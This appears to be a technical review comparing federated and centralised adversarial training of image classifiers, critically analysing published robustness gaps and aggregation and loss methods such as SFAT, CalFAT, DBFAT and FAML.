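1. Use the same network, images, training budget and adversarial share in both runs.
2. Give both runs the same number of tuning attempts, and add a fully tuned centralised baseline if possible.
3. Report passes over the data, successive updates and the optimiser for each run.
4. Choose both saved models by the same rule, on validation images.
5. Run AutoAttack on each model, and state the budget in original pixel values.
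6. Check for gradient masking with a gradient-free attack, a transfer attack and a very large budget.
7. Assume that the attacker has the shared model, and report attacks by outsiders separately.
8. Repeat both runs at least three times, and report the spread across runs and across clients.
9. Give the best published centralised result next to the matched baseline.

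## What published comparisons with centralised training found

Published robustness gaps range from 64 points in the centralised model's favour to 8 points in the federated model's. Few studies have trained both kinds of model adversarially on the same data. The two oldest, from 2020 and 2021, still provide the strongest evidence, because the CIFAR-10 comparisons from 2023 and 2025 rely on attacks that don't seem to work properly.

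### The first comparison

Zizzo and colleagues split MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 equally among 51 clients, all of which took part in every round. They kept FE-MNIST divided by user. The table gives clean accuracy first, then robust accuracy under PGD.

| Dataset | Centralised | Federated | Robustness gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2%, 92.8% | 99.1%, 90.9% | 1.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.3%, 80.4% | 88.7%, 69.4% | 10.9 |
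| CIFAR-10 | 75.2%, 38.6% | 70.3%, 35.6% | 3.0 |
| FE-MNIST | 82.1%, 37.2% | 72.3%, 33.7% | 3.5 |

The MNIST gap may just be variation between runs. When Zizzo and colleagues replaced the plain average with Trimmed Mean, with no malicious clients, robust accuracy rose to 92.8%, matching the centralised model.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the server averaged the models after every batch, so these runs are weak evidence about federations whose clients train for whole epochs. The clients' models also had little time to drift apart between averaging steps, which makes the 11-point gap on Fashion-MNIST hard to explain.

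Averaging probably didn't cause it. Zizzo and colleagues tried four ways of combining the updates on Fashion-MNIST without malicious clients. Robust accuracy was 69.4% with the plain average, 69.1% with Trimmed Mean, 70.0% with Krum and 70.0% with Bulyan, which combines Krum and Trimmed Mean. Because Krum keeps only one client's update, each round amounts to one weight update on one batch, much as in centralised training. The result was still ten points below the centralised model. (On MNIST, Krum did cost nine points compared with averaging, so discarding updates isn't always harmless.)

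The optimiser and the length of training are more likely causes. The clients used Adam. If a client restarts Adam every round, the running estimate of gradient size contains only one gradient, so every weight moves by about the full learning rate, however small its gradient is. Zizzo and colleagues don't report whether the clients kept their estimates between rounds, or how long they trained either kind of model.

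On FE-MNIST, the federated model's robust accuracy was only slightly lower than the centralised model's, but its clean accuracy was almost ten points lower. Of the images that each model classified correctly without an attack, about 45% stayed correct under attack for the centralised model and 47% for the federated one, assuming that every image classified correctly under attack was also classified correctly without one. The federated model's correct answers were therefore no easier to change by attack. The same is true on CIFAR-10, where about 51% stayed correct for both models. On Fashion-MNIST, 90% stayed correct for the centralised model but only 78% for the federated one.

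The FE-MNIST comparison has a weakness besides the difference in optimisers. Zizzo and colleagues report the best of several federated schedules, but not the share of adversarial examples that the centralised run used after its initial stage at 0.1. The federated model was 3.5 points behind the centralised one with the best schedule, and 9.5 points behind with the schedule that switched to a share of 0.5.

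### The same networks on IID and skewed data

Shah and colleagues (2021) ran the most informative comparison. They trained each of three networks centrally, then with five clients on IID data, and then with five clients on skewed data. The clients trained for one local epoch per round. The table gives only clean accuracy for the ordinary models because they had no robustness.

| Network | Data | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training | Gap, in points |
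|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIN | Centralised | 88% | 75% | 42% | |
| NIN | IID | 87% | 74.5% | 42% | 0 |
| NIN | Skewed | 78.5% | 67% | 36% | 6 |
| VGG-9 | Centralised | 91% | 75% | 44% | |
| VGG-9 | IID | 90% | 75% | 44% | 0 |
| VGG-9 | Skewed | 86% | 68.5% | 36% | 8 |
| EMNIST network | Centralised | 87% | 84.5% | 72% | |
| EMNIST network | IID | 86.5% | 84% | 72% | 0 |
| EMNIST network | Skewed | 82.5% | 84% | 58% | 14 |

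Federated averaging caused no measurable loss of robustness in any of the three networks when the data were IID, but it reduced robustness by between 6 and 14 points when the data were skewed. The largest of the three gaps was on EMNIST, where clean accuracy under adversarial training hardly changed, so checking only clean accuracy would have missed it.

Shah and colleagues conclude that skewed data lowers both clean and robust accuracy much more under adversarial training than under ordinary training, but their figures don't support this for clean accuracy. Moving from IID to skewed data lowered VGG-9's clean accuracy by 6.5 points in adversarial training and 4 points in ordinary training. The other two models lost less in adversarial training than in ordinary training (7.5 points compared with 8.5, and 0 compared with 4).

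The EMNIST gap may be the largest because that split was the most extreme. On CIFAR-10, each client had 2% of the images in each class other than its own, or 100 images per class. On EMNIST, it had 0.1%, which is two or three images per class.

All these figures come from single runs under ten-step PGD and are rounded to about half a point. The larger gaps are still unlikely to be chance, because when Zhu and colleagues repeated a similar five-client experiment on skewed CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 32.6% with a standard deviation of 0.01 points. AutoAttack lowered it to 29.2%, so ten-step PGD probably overstates the robustness of Shah and colleagues' federated models by a few points. It is unknown whether it overstates the centralised models' robustness by as much.

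Shah and colleagues also trained with two and ten clients, so readers can compare the gap at different levels of skew. The next table gives the total variation distance between one client's mix of classes and the whole dataset's. All runs used one local epoch per round.

| Clients | Distance, CIFAR-10 | Gap, NIN | Gap, VGG-9 | Distance, EMNIST | Gap, EMNIST network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 7.5 |
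| 5 | 0.72 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 0.80 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 10.8 | 10.1 | 0.89 | 15.5 |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of clients from two to ten cut the steps per round from 782 to 157. This should have reduced drift, but the gap with centralised training grew. However, the gaps with ten clients are too high because neither network had finished converging.

The number of clients doesn't seem to matter much by itself. When Zhu and colleagues increased it from 10 to 50 on skewed CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed between 31.2% and 33.0%. They also compared a centralised run with a five-client federated run, and the federated model lost much more robustness late in training. The gap would therefore be larger between the final models than between the best models from each run.

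### CIFAR-10 again in 2023 and 2025

*Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2023) compared centralised and federated training using a modified ResNet-18. Every client took part in all 100 rounds and trained for three local epochs per round, or one when each client held a single class. Dang and colleagues repeated most of the federated results in their December 2025 paper and added experiments on data sharing.

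In addition to FGSM and PGD, they used two attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the model, Carlini–Wagner (C&W) and DeepFool.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | C&W | DeepFool | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 78.7% | 65.4% | 81% | 83% | Not reported |
| 5 clients, IID | 80.8% | 63.1% | 81% | 79% | 71% |
| 10 clients, IID | 66.2% | 51.5% | 76% | 76% | 77% |
| 10 clients, two classes each | 57.8% | 54% | 57% | 62% | 59% |
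| 10 clients, one class each | 11.0% | 1.6% | 11% | 12% | 11% |

The centralised model's accuracy under C&W and DeepFool is higher than its clean accuracy. The likely cause is again the random noise in the test images, which had a standard deviation of about 25 brightness levels, compared with a budget of only 8 for FGSM and PGD. DeepFool stops as soon as an image crosses into another class, so noise added afterwards can easily push the image back. An attacker who knew about the noise could allow for it by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

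Noise also affects the headline figure of 65.4% accuracy under FGSM. A centralised model trained on PGD examples, with no noise added in training or testing, was 47.1% accurate on FGSM images. Dang and colleagues introduced noise in both stages at once, so the 18-point improvement doesn't show how much more robust the model itself became.

The paper describes its IID results as comparable to centralised training, based on C&W, DeepFool and PGD. It gives no centralised accuracy for PGD, but reports that the ten-client model is 5% ahead, which implies a centralised accuracy of about 72%. Of the four attacks, only FGSM lowers accuracy below the clean figure in every row of the results table. Under FGSM, the gap with centralised training is 2.3 points with five clients and 13.9 with ten. Clean accuracy fell by a similar amount with ten clients, so that model may simply have needed more training.

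The results for skewed data depend even more on the attack. According to the 2023 abstract, robust accuracy fell by 25% under C&W and 23.4% under PGD when each client had two classes instead of IID data. These are relative reductions, equal to 19 and 18 percentage points. Under FGSM, accuracy rose by 2.5 points. With one class per client, the model did little better than guessing on clean images, so its 64-point gap reflects a general failure to learn.

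The 2025 paper reports a much worse result for two classes per client, with 26.7% clean accuracy and 24.5% FGSM accuracy. Its introduction compares this run, which used five clients and 50 rounds, with the IID run, which used ten clients and 100 rounds, so the difference isn't due to skew alone.

The effect of partial participation on the gap is unknown. Dang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that federated training matches centralised training "especially when all participants are included", but they did no runs with fewer participants. In the FE-MNIST experiment and in Li, Gao and Wang's, only some of the clients trained in each round, but neither study varied the number.

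### Sharing part of the data

Dang and colleagues proposed reducing skew by giving every client some images of every class. They set aside a pool of 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images per class and divided the remaining 40,000 images among the clients. Each client also received a random part of the pool.

In the 2023 experiments, each client received half the pool. With two classes per client, this raised clean accuracy from 57.8% to 85.0% and FGSM accuracy from 54% to 64%. With one class per client, FGSM accuracy rose from 1.6% to 41.2%. The 2025 paper varied the shared part from 0 to 100% of the pool, using five clients with two classes each. The table gives some of the results.

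| Part of the pool shared | Images added per client | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 26.7% | 24.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 62.4% | 50.9% |
| 40% | 4,000 | 70.1% | 54.8% |
| 70% | 7,000 | 70.3% | 56.0% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 75.3% | 51.5% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 73.3% | 56.6% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 73.8% | 56.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 10%, which gave each client about 100 images of every class. The later ups and downs, such as the fall at 80%, look like variation between single runs.

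With 10% sharing, about 91% of a client's images still come from its own two classes. The figure is 92% in Shah and colleagues' five-client split, where each client also has 100 images of every other class. Shah and colleagues' non-IID setting is therefore close to Dang and colleagues' non-IID setting with 10% sharing. This probably explains much of the difference between a gap of 6 to 8 points in one study and 41 points in the other.

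Some of the benefit may come from extra training rather than reduced skew. With the whole pool, a client has 18,000 images instead of 8,000, so three local epochs contain more than twice as many steps. Running the unshared version for more rounds would separate the two effects. The comparison also lacks a centralised model trained on the pool alone. The server could train one on the 10,000 shared images without any federation, and the federated model ought to beat it.

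Dang and colleagues did not measure how much sharing images reduces privacy. The full pool is a fifth of the training set, and even the 10% version copies images to other members, who can keep them. Secure aggregation and differential privacy, as federations normally apply them, protect updates and statistics but not images that clients share. A malicious member could also use shared images to help train a substitute model for transfer attacks. Hospitals would need permission to pass patients' scans to one another, and they often federate to avoid this.

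Public images would avoid most of these problems if they resembled the clients' data closely enough. An organisation that can share real images should start with a small number per class, since the results give little reason to share more.

### The gaps side by side

The next table adds the fully trained models of Li, Gao and Wang, whose comparison at equal clean accuracy appears in the previous section. A negative gap means the federated model was more robust. Gaps under different attacks aren't directly comparable.

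| Study | Data and network | Clients' data | Attack | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues | MNIST | Equal parts | 40-step PGD | 1.8 |
| Zizzo and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | Equal parts | 15-step PGD | 10.9 |
| Zizzo and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Equal parts | 10-step PGD | 3.0 |
| Zizzo and colleagues | FE-MNIST | By user | PGD, up to 40 steps | 3.5 |
| Shah and colleagues | CIFAR-10, NIN and VGG-9 | IID | 10-step PGD | 0 |
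| Shah and colleagues | CIFAR-10, NIN and VGG-9 | Skewed | 10-step PGD | 6 and 8 |
| Shah and colleagues | EMNIST | IID | 10-step PGD | 0 |
| Shah and colleagues | EMNIST | Skewed | 10-step PGD | 14 |
| Li, Gao and Wang | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | IID | 10-step PGD | 7.0 |
| Li, Gao and Wang | CIFAR-10, small network | IID | 10-step PGD | 4.5 |
| Li, Gao and Wang | ImageNet200, ResNet-50 | IID | 10-step PGD | −8.3 |
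| Dang and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10, 5 clients | IID | FGSM with noise | 2.3 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10, 10 clients | IID | FGSM with noise | 13.9 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10, 10 clients | Two classes each | FGSM with noise | 11.4 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10, 10 clients | One class each | FGSM with noise | 63.8 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10, 5 clients | Two classes each | FGSM with noise | 40.9 |

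The last row uses the centralised accuracy of 65.4%, which the 2025 paper also reports.

### Conflicting citations of the 2020 study

Later papers cite the 2020 study by Zizzo and colleagues for opposite findings. According to Zhu and colleagues, it found a "large performance gap" between federated and centralised adversarial training, especially on non-IID data. Dang and colleagues' 2023 paper cites it as evidence that the two are comparable on IID data. Their 2025 paper cites it for a significant drop in clean and robust accuracy in its review of related work, but for results close to centralised training in the discussion of its own IID experiments.

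Zizzo and colleagues' wording allows both readings. They call the drop on the three evenly divided datasets modest and conclude that comparable robustness is achievable on datasets built for federated learning. They also describe a gap between idealised and realistic federations, meaning that training was much harder on FE-MNIST.

Their figures support the description "comparable" for robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FE-MNIST, and "large gap" on Fashion-MNIST. The figures don't support the claim that the robustness gap is especially large on non-IID data. FE-MNIST is the only one of the four datasets described as non-IID, and its robustness gap is a third of Fashion-MNIST's. The federated model's robust accuracy on FE-MNIST is low, at 33.7%, but the centralised model reached only 37.2%. FE-MNIST does, however, have the largest gap in clean accuracy of the four.

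The study also can't show how much non-IID data matters, because Zizzo and colleagues didn't train on an IID version of FE-MNIST or a skewed version of the other datasets. Shah and colleagues' results are a better source for the effect of skew.

### Skewed data, local training or unequal tuning

Skewed data is the best-supported cause of the gap. When Shah and colleagues changed how the data was divided but kept the network, optimiser and number of local epochs the same, the gap grew from zero to between 6 and 14 points. Skew can't be the only cause, because Li, Gao and Wang found a 7-point gap with IID data on CIFAR-10, and the 11-point gap on Fashion-MNIST arose without deliberate skew.

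The amount of local training also affects the gap, at least when the data are skewed. The next table shows the gap between Shah and colleagues' five-client runs with plain averaging and the same centralised models.

| Network | E = 1 | E = 5 | E = 20 | E = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIN | 6.0 | | 14.2 | 17.5 |
| VGG-9 | 8.3 | | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| EMNIST network | 14.0 | 18.7 | 25.0 | |

The gap for NIN more than doubles between one and twenty local epochs, but the runs with more local epochs also trained more in total. None of these studies compared one local epoch with many on IID data under a reliable attack. Li, Gao and Wang's ResNet-50 trained for five local epochs per round and had a larger gap than their small network, which trained for one, but the two also differed in architecture and total training. Long local training can't explain the Fashion-MNIST gap, because those clients averaged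 after every batch.

Unequal tuning could explain many of the smaller gaps. Dang and colleagues trained their centralised model with both a fixed learning rate and one that fell during training, and FGSM accuracy was 65.4% with one and 56.0% with the other. (The 2023 paper reports the higher figure for the falling rate, and the 2025 paper reports it for the fixed rate.) Their five-client federated model trailed the stronger centralised baseline by 2 points but would have led the weaker one by 7.

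Shah and colleagues' comparison is less exposed to this problem, since they list the same optimiser settings for all runs on a dataset, and their federated models matched the centralised ones on IID data. But settings that suit IID clients may not suit skewed ones, and the paper reports no separate learning-rate search for the skewed runs. Better tuning might therefore have recovered some of the 6 to 14 points.

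## Changing the algorithm when tuning leaves a gap

When client data are skewed, tuning may not close the gap with centralised training. Shah and colleagues' federated models stayed 6 to 14 points below the centralised ones even with one local epoch per round. Several groups have since changed how the server combines the clients' models or the objective that clients minimise. These changes often raise accuracy under PGD by several points, but the gains tend to shrink under AutoAttack, and each method adds its own hyperparameters.

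### Favouring clients with low adversarial loss

Zhu and colleagues changed the averaging weights. In their method, Slack Federated Adversarial Training (SFAT), clients train as usual and also report their average loss on adversarial examples. The server then does the following:

1. It multiplies each client's loss by that client's share of the data and sorts the results.
2. It gives the K̂ clients with the lowest results a factor P of 1 + α, and all the others a factor of 1 − α.
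3. It averages the models using these factors:

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ Pₖ · nₖ · wₖ / Σₖ Pₖ · nₖ

The slack α lies between 0, which gives plain averaging, and 1. It is unrelated to the PGD step size. K̂ can be at most half the number of clients.

Take five clients with equal amounts of data, K̂ = 1 and α = 1/6, the value that Zhu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

| Client | Adversarial loss | Factor | Weight in plain averaging | Weight in SFAT |
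|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 7/6 | 20% | 25.9% |
| B | 1.5 | 5/6 | 20% | 18.5% |
| C | 1.6 | 5/6 | 20% | 18.5% |
| D | 1.9 | 5/6 | 20% | 18.5% |
| E | 2.3 | 5/6 | 20% | 18.5% |

Client A now counts 1.4 times as much as each of the others. If A returns 0.9 for a network weight and the others return 0.4, the averaged value is 0.53 instead of 0.50.

Zhu and colleagues' measurements of drift only weakly support their view that a high adversarial loss is a sign that a client's attacks have made its model more biased towards its own data. After 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, SFAT had reduced the average distance between client models and the shared model from 23.5 to 21.9. FedProx, an older method that penalises clients for moving away from the shared model, reduced it to 12.6. Yet robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD was 37.1% with SFAT and 33.8% with FedProx, so something other than this distance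 must explain most of SFAT's advantage.

The convergence theory is no more convincing. One of Zhu and colleagues' bounds contains the factor 1 + αξ/N, where N is the total number of images and ξ is the number held by favoured clients minus the number held by the rest. In the example above the factor is 0.9, which is also the sum of the five weights before the server rescales them. Zhu and colleagues interpret this factor as faster convergence, but weights that sum to 0.9 simply make the objective 10% smaller everywhere, which makes its gradients smaller too. The advantage disappears when the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

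### How much of the gap SFAT closes

Zhu and colleagues also trained a centralised model adversarially on each dataset. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at a budget of 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on SVHN. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten. In Scaffold, another method from ordinary federated learning, each client corrects its steps using an estimate of how its gradient differs from the federation's.

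| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 34.5% | 15.4% | 70.9% |
| Plain averaging, IID | 34.0% | 13.0% | 70.1% |
| Plain averaging, skewed | 29.2% | 12.2% | 66.5% |
| SFAT, skewed | 32.4% | 12.4% | 68.6% |
| Scaffold, skewed | 31.0% | 15.4% | 66.7% |
| Scaffold with SFAT, skewed | 33.3% | 15.9% | 67.9% |

With skewed data, SFAT reduced the robustness gap from 5.3 to 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and from 4.4 to 2.3 points on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, SFAT made almost no difference, while Scaffold alone closed the whole gap. But Scaffold roughly doubles the traffic, and it failed to converge in an experiment on CelebA with 455 clients. In the same experiment, SFAT raised robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 22.2% to 24.1%.

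The true gaps are probably larger than this table shows, because the centralised models look undertrained. Shah and colleagues' centralised NIN reached 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the same network reached only 66.5% here. On CIFAR-100, a federated model trained with Scaffold on IID data had 43.8% clean accuracy, eight points more than the centralised model.

SFAT's advantage over plain averaging is better supported. In repeated CIFAR-10 runs with ten local epochs per round, it gained 4.6 points under PGD and 2.5 under AutoAttack. It also gained almost four points under PGD with one local epoch. On SVHN with 20 clients, Zhu and colleagues tried five participation rates, from a fifth of the clients per round to all of them, and SFAT helped at every rate. Plain averaging lost less than a point of robust accuracy at the lowest rate, so partial participation did little harm in this setting.

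The next table shows how the results change with the ratio of the favoured client's weight to the others'. Robust accuracy is measured under twenty-step PGD. A ratio below 1 reverses the method.

| Relative weight | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40.5% | 24.4% | 58.6% |
| 0.8 | 50.5% | 27.9% | 64.4% |
| 1.0 (plain averaging) | 57.5% | 32.6% | 68.9% |
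| 1.2 | 62.3% | 35.8% | 71.7% |
| 1.4 | 63.4% | 36.2% | 73.1% |

Elsewhere, Zhu and colleagues report 37.2% for the CIFAR-10 run at a ratio of 1.4. With either figure, a ratio of 1.2 gives most of the improvement on both datasets. Zhu and colleagues chose different ratios for different datasets and optimisers, so SFAT received a search that plain averaging didn't. However, the gain is too large and too consistent across ratios for that search to explain it.

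### Clients with unusual data

SFAT gives less weight to clients with a high loss, but a client may have a high loss because its images are rare or difficult. A hospital that treats unusual cases would then have less influence on the shared model, even though its patients may need the protection most.

In the example, the worst-served client drops slightly, from 20% to 18.5%, as do three others. Zhu and colleagues found that each of the five clients was favoured at some point during training on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, they held out some of each client's images for testing. Robust accuracy rose for every client, by 0.1 to 1.5 points, and the client with the lowest accuracy gained 1.5.

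Agnostic federated learning, a method designed for fairness, does the opposite and gives more weight to clients with high losses. The first two rows of the table above show that a similar rule lowered average robust accuracy considerably, but these averages don't show whether the worst-off clients gained anything.

In these experiments every client specialised in its own group of classes, so no client's data was consistently more unusual than the rest. But a hospital with a different scanner could stay among the high-loss clients in every round. The server can check for this by logging how often it favours each client and measuring each client's robust accuracy.

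A low loss can also mean that a client's data is one-sided. If 90% of a client's images show cats and 10% show dogs, a model that assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9 for every image has a loss of only 0.33. If the client has equal numbers of each, the model has to tell the animals apart to get below 0.69. SFAT could therefore favour the client whose model has learned least about the images.

The sorting rule causes another problem when clients have different amounts of data. Because the server multiplies each client's loss by its share of the data, a client with 1,000 images and a loss of 2.3 ranks ahead of one with 10,000 images and a loss of 1.2, despite its higher loss. The rule therefore tends to favour small clients, which have little weight in the average anyway. SFAT still gained 1.8 points under PGD on SVHN when ten clients had between 50 and 16,700 images each. A malicious client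 could also report a false low loss to increase its weight.

FedWAvg, Aldahdooh and colleagues' aggregation rule for vision transformers, sets each client's averaging weight by comparing the client's final layer with the shared model's, so it doesn't depend on reported losses. They reported that it made models trained on skewed data more robust than other aggregation rules did. The comparison can't distinguish drift from unusual data, though, so the fairness objection applies here too. Some of their transformers reached 98% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, far higher than the convolutional networks in the other experiments, so robust accuracies from the two groups aren't comparable.

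### Correcting the loss for skewed labels

Instead of adjusting the average afterwards, clients can try to prevent their models from diverging. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, did this by building each client's class frequencies into its loss. The client adds the logarithm of these frequencies to the network's class scores (logits) during training:

loss = −log softmax_y( f(x′) + log π ), where π_c = n_c / n + δ for each class c

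Here f(x′) is the list of class scores for the adversarial image x′, n_c is the number of the client's images in class c, and n is the client's total number of images. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and the loss uses the probability of the correct class y. The small constant δ avoids taking the logarithm of zero when the client has no images in a class. The correction applies only in training, so the shared model uses f alone to classify new images.

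Suppose a client has 90 images of cats and 10 of dogs, and its network still gives both classes a score of zero for every image. Each image pushes the score of its correct class up by 1 minus the probability the network gives that class.

| | Ordinary loss | Calibrated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat" | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Push towards "cat" from each cat image | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Push towards "dog" from each dog image | 0.5 | 0.9 |
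| Net push from all 100 images | 40 towards "cat" | 0 |

With the ordinary loss, the network starts to favour cats before it has learned what they look like. For an image with no useful information, training settles when the cat score exceeds the dog score by ln 9, or about 2.2. A second client with 10 cats and 90 dogs settles at the same difference in favour of dogs. With the calibrated loss, both clients keep the two scores equal for such an image, which removes one cause of divergence between them.

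If a client has no dog images, the ordinary loss keeps pushing its dog score down. With δ = 0.001, for example, the calibrated loss first subtracts about 7 from the dog score, so training on cat images hardly changes it. The global model then learns about dogs mostly from the clients that have dog images.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, calibrated clients end up with identical models. The proof assumes that images of a given class follow the same distribution at every client, and that each client finds the single best set of weights. The first assumption fails if, for example, clients photograph cats with different cameras. The second doesn't hold for neural networks, because many different sets of weights give the same predictions.

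CalFAT also changes the attack used in training. PGD maximises the difference between the calibrated predictions for the adversarial and clean images, instead of the loss on the correct label. Most of the benefit comes from the calibrated loss, though. When Chen and colleagues added only this loss to plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD rose from 26.7% to 30.7%, compared with 31.1% for the full method.

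### What calibration recovers

Their main experiments used five clients, one local epoch per round and 150 rounds. They divided each class among the clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter controls the skew. They usually set this parameter to 0.1, which leaves some clients with no images of some classes. The table compares the results with those for IID data.

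| Method on CIFAR-10 | Clean, IID | Clean, skewed | Robust, IID | Robust, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 75.9% | 47.0% | 42.2% | 26.7% |
| CalFAT | 74.2% | 64.7% | 44.7% | 31.1% |

Skewed data lowered clean accuracy by 29 points in plain training and by 10 with CalFAT. It lowered robust accuracy by 15 points in plain training and by 14 with CalFAT. CalFAT therefore recovered most of the clean accuracy lost to skew but hardly any of the robust accuracy. Part of its lead in robust accuracy also exists with IID data, where all classes are about equally frequent and the calibration does almost nothing, so that part probably comes from the different attack.

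Under AutoAttack, CalFAT's lead over plain training nearly disappears, with robust accuracies of 22.9% and 22.5% respectively in the skewed setting. The results at other levels of skew conflict with one another, as this table shows.

| Concentration parameter | Plain training | CalFAT, comparison with other methods | CalFAT, test of its components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21.3% | 25.7% | 20.4% |
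| 0.2 | 24.9% | 26.3% | 23.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.6% | 26.8% | 23.2% |

The last two columns should describe the same models, since their clean and PGD accuracies agree almost exactly. Under AutoAttack, CalFAT leads plain training by one to four points if the middle column is right, but is slightly behind at all three levels if the last column is right.

Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate, number of rounds and other settings for every method, so some methods may have been tuned better than others. On SVHN, plain adversarial training had 19.6% clean accuracy. About the same share of test images show the digit 1, so the model had probably learned to predict 1 for every image. Plain adversarial training reached 91% in Zhu and colleagues' SVHN experiments, which used half the perturbation budget and a different split. Starting with a smaller share of adversarial examples, as on FE-MNIST,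 might have prevented the baseline's failure.

CalFAT reached 84.2% clean accuracy on SVHN under the settings that made plain training fail. It also did best on SVHN with fully adversarial batches (a share of 1), where its robust accuracy under PGD was 41.6%, compared with 37.3% at a share of 0.5. Calibration may therefore improve reliability more than robustness, by letting a federation train on fully adversarial batches without a special schedule.

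CalFAT's benefit depends on the network and the number of clients. Under PGD, its gain over plain training was about 5 points with two smaller networks and 18 with a ResNet-18. With 100 clients instead of five, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 31% to 16%, less than a point above plain training. None of these comparisons includes a centralised model, so they rank CalFAT among federated methods but don't measure its gap with centralised training.

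### Using the shared model as a guide

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, had a different aim, which was to recover clean accuracy while keeping robust accuracy as high as possible. Their method, DBFAT, has each client minimise

ρ · CE( local model on x′, y ) + β · KL( local model on x′ ‖ shared model on x )

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the adversarial image x′. KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. Minimising it moves the local model's prediction for x′ towards the shared model's prediction for the clean image x, and β controls how strongly. The shared model has learned from all the clients, so its predictions should be less biased than those of a model trained on one client's data.

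The weight ρ gives more importance to images near the decision boundary, meaning those that PGD can turn into errors in few steps. If image i needs dᵢ steps, its weight is

ρᵢ = 1 − dᵢ / (sum of d over the batch)

For four images that need 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps, the weights are 0.94, 0.89, 0.72 and 0.44. In larger batches the weights become almost equal. In a batch of 32 where half the images need one step and half need ten, they are 0.99 and 0.94. So it is surprising that removing the weights lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.7 points and average robust accuracy by 1.9, more than removing the KL term did. The implementation may differ from the formula, or the difference may be due to variation between runs.

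Zhang and colleagues used 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. On skewed CIFAR-10 data, DBFAT had 52.2% clean accuracy and 21.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 15.3% and 8.6% for plain adversarial training. In a separate survey of methods in the same paper, plain adversarial training had 46.8% clean accuracy on skewed CIFAR-10 and averaged 26.8% over four attacks, while DBFAT averaged 25.1% over the same attacks in the main comparison. The two experiments may have divided the data differently, but DBFAT's large lead on skewed data depends on a baseline that had barely learned anything. On IID data, where plain adversarial training worked properly, DBFAT led by 13 points in clean accuracy and 2 points under AutoAttack.

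Results also depend heavily on β. The robust accuracies below are averages over four attacks.

| β | Clean, MNIST | Robust, MNIST | Clean, Fashion-MNIST | Robust, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.6% | 44.1% | 61.0% | 45.3% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 47.4% | 65.4% | 42.3% |
| 1.5 | 98.5% | 53.2% | 74.9% | 44.1% |
| 2 | 98.1% | 34.2% | 75.6% | 47.8% |
| 4 | 98.3% | 26.6% | 81.7% | 37.4% |

On MNIST, raising β from 1.5 to 2 lowered robust accuracy by 19 points and clean accuracy by less than half a point. On Fashion-MNIST, β = 4 gave the highest clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was more than ten points lower than with β = 2. Zhang and colleagues compared centralised and federated models only after ordinary training, when neither had any robustness, so DBFAT's effect on the robustness gap is unknown.

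### Meta-learning with drift penalties

The shared model can be wrong, so it isn't always a good guide. *When Data is Scarce, Learn to Adapt* (Hossain, Fime and Imteaj, CVPR 2026) allows for this in a method called FAML. It uses meta-learning, which trains a model so that a small further update adapts it well to new data. Each client makes an inner update, then an outer update that accounts for the effect of the inner one. FAML trains for robustness only in the outer update, which takes less computation than running attacks in both.

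FAML adds two penalties that pull a client's predictions towards the shared model's, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. A mask weakens the penalties where the shared model is uncertain or wrong. Hossain and colleagues added these components one at a time on SVHN, ending with a moving average.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-learning with a robustness term | 79.4% | 37.5% |
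| With the clean penalty | 77.1% | 34.4% |
| With both penalties | 77.0% | 35.2% |
| With both penalties and the mask | 85.1% | 43.2% |
| With a moving average as well | 85.3% | 45.9% |

Without the mask, the penalties did more harm than good. DBFAT similarly follows the shared model but has no such mask, which might contribute to its sensitivity to β, although nobody has tested this directly.

SPEED Lab, the three researchers' group at Florida Atlantic University, reports that FAML needs only 20% of the training data and a single client that trains adversarially, and that each round takes 3.5 times less computation than the best competing method. This would be a stronger version of FedRBN, with which Hong and colleagues spread robustness from a fifth of the users.

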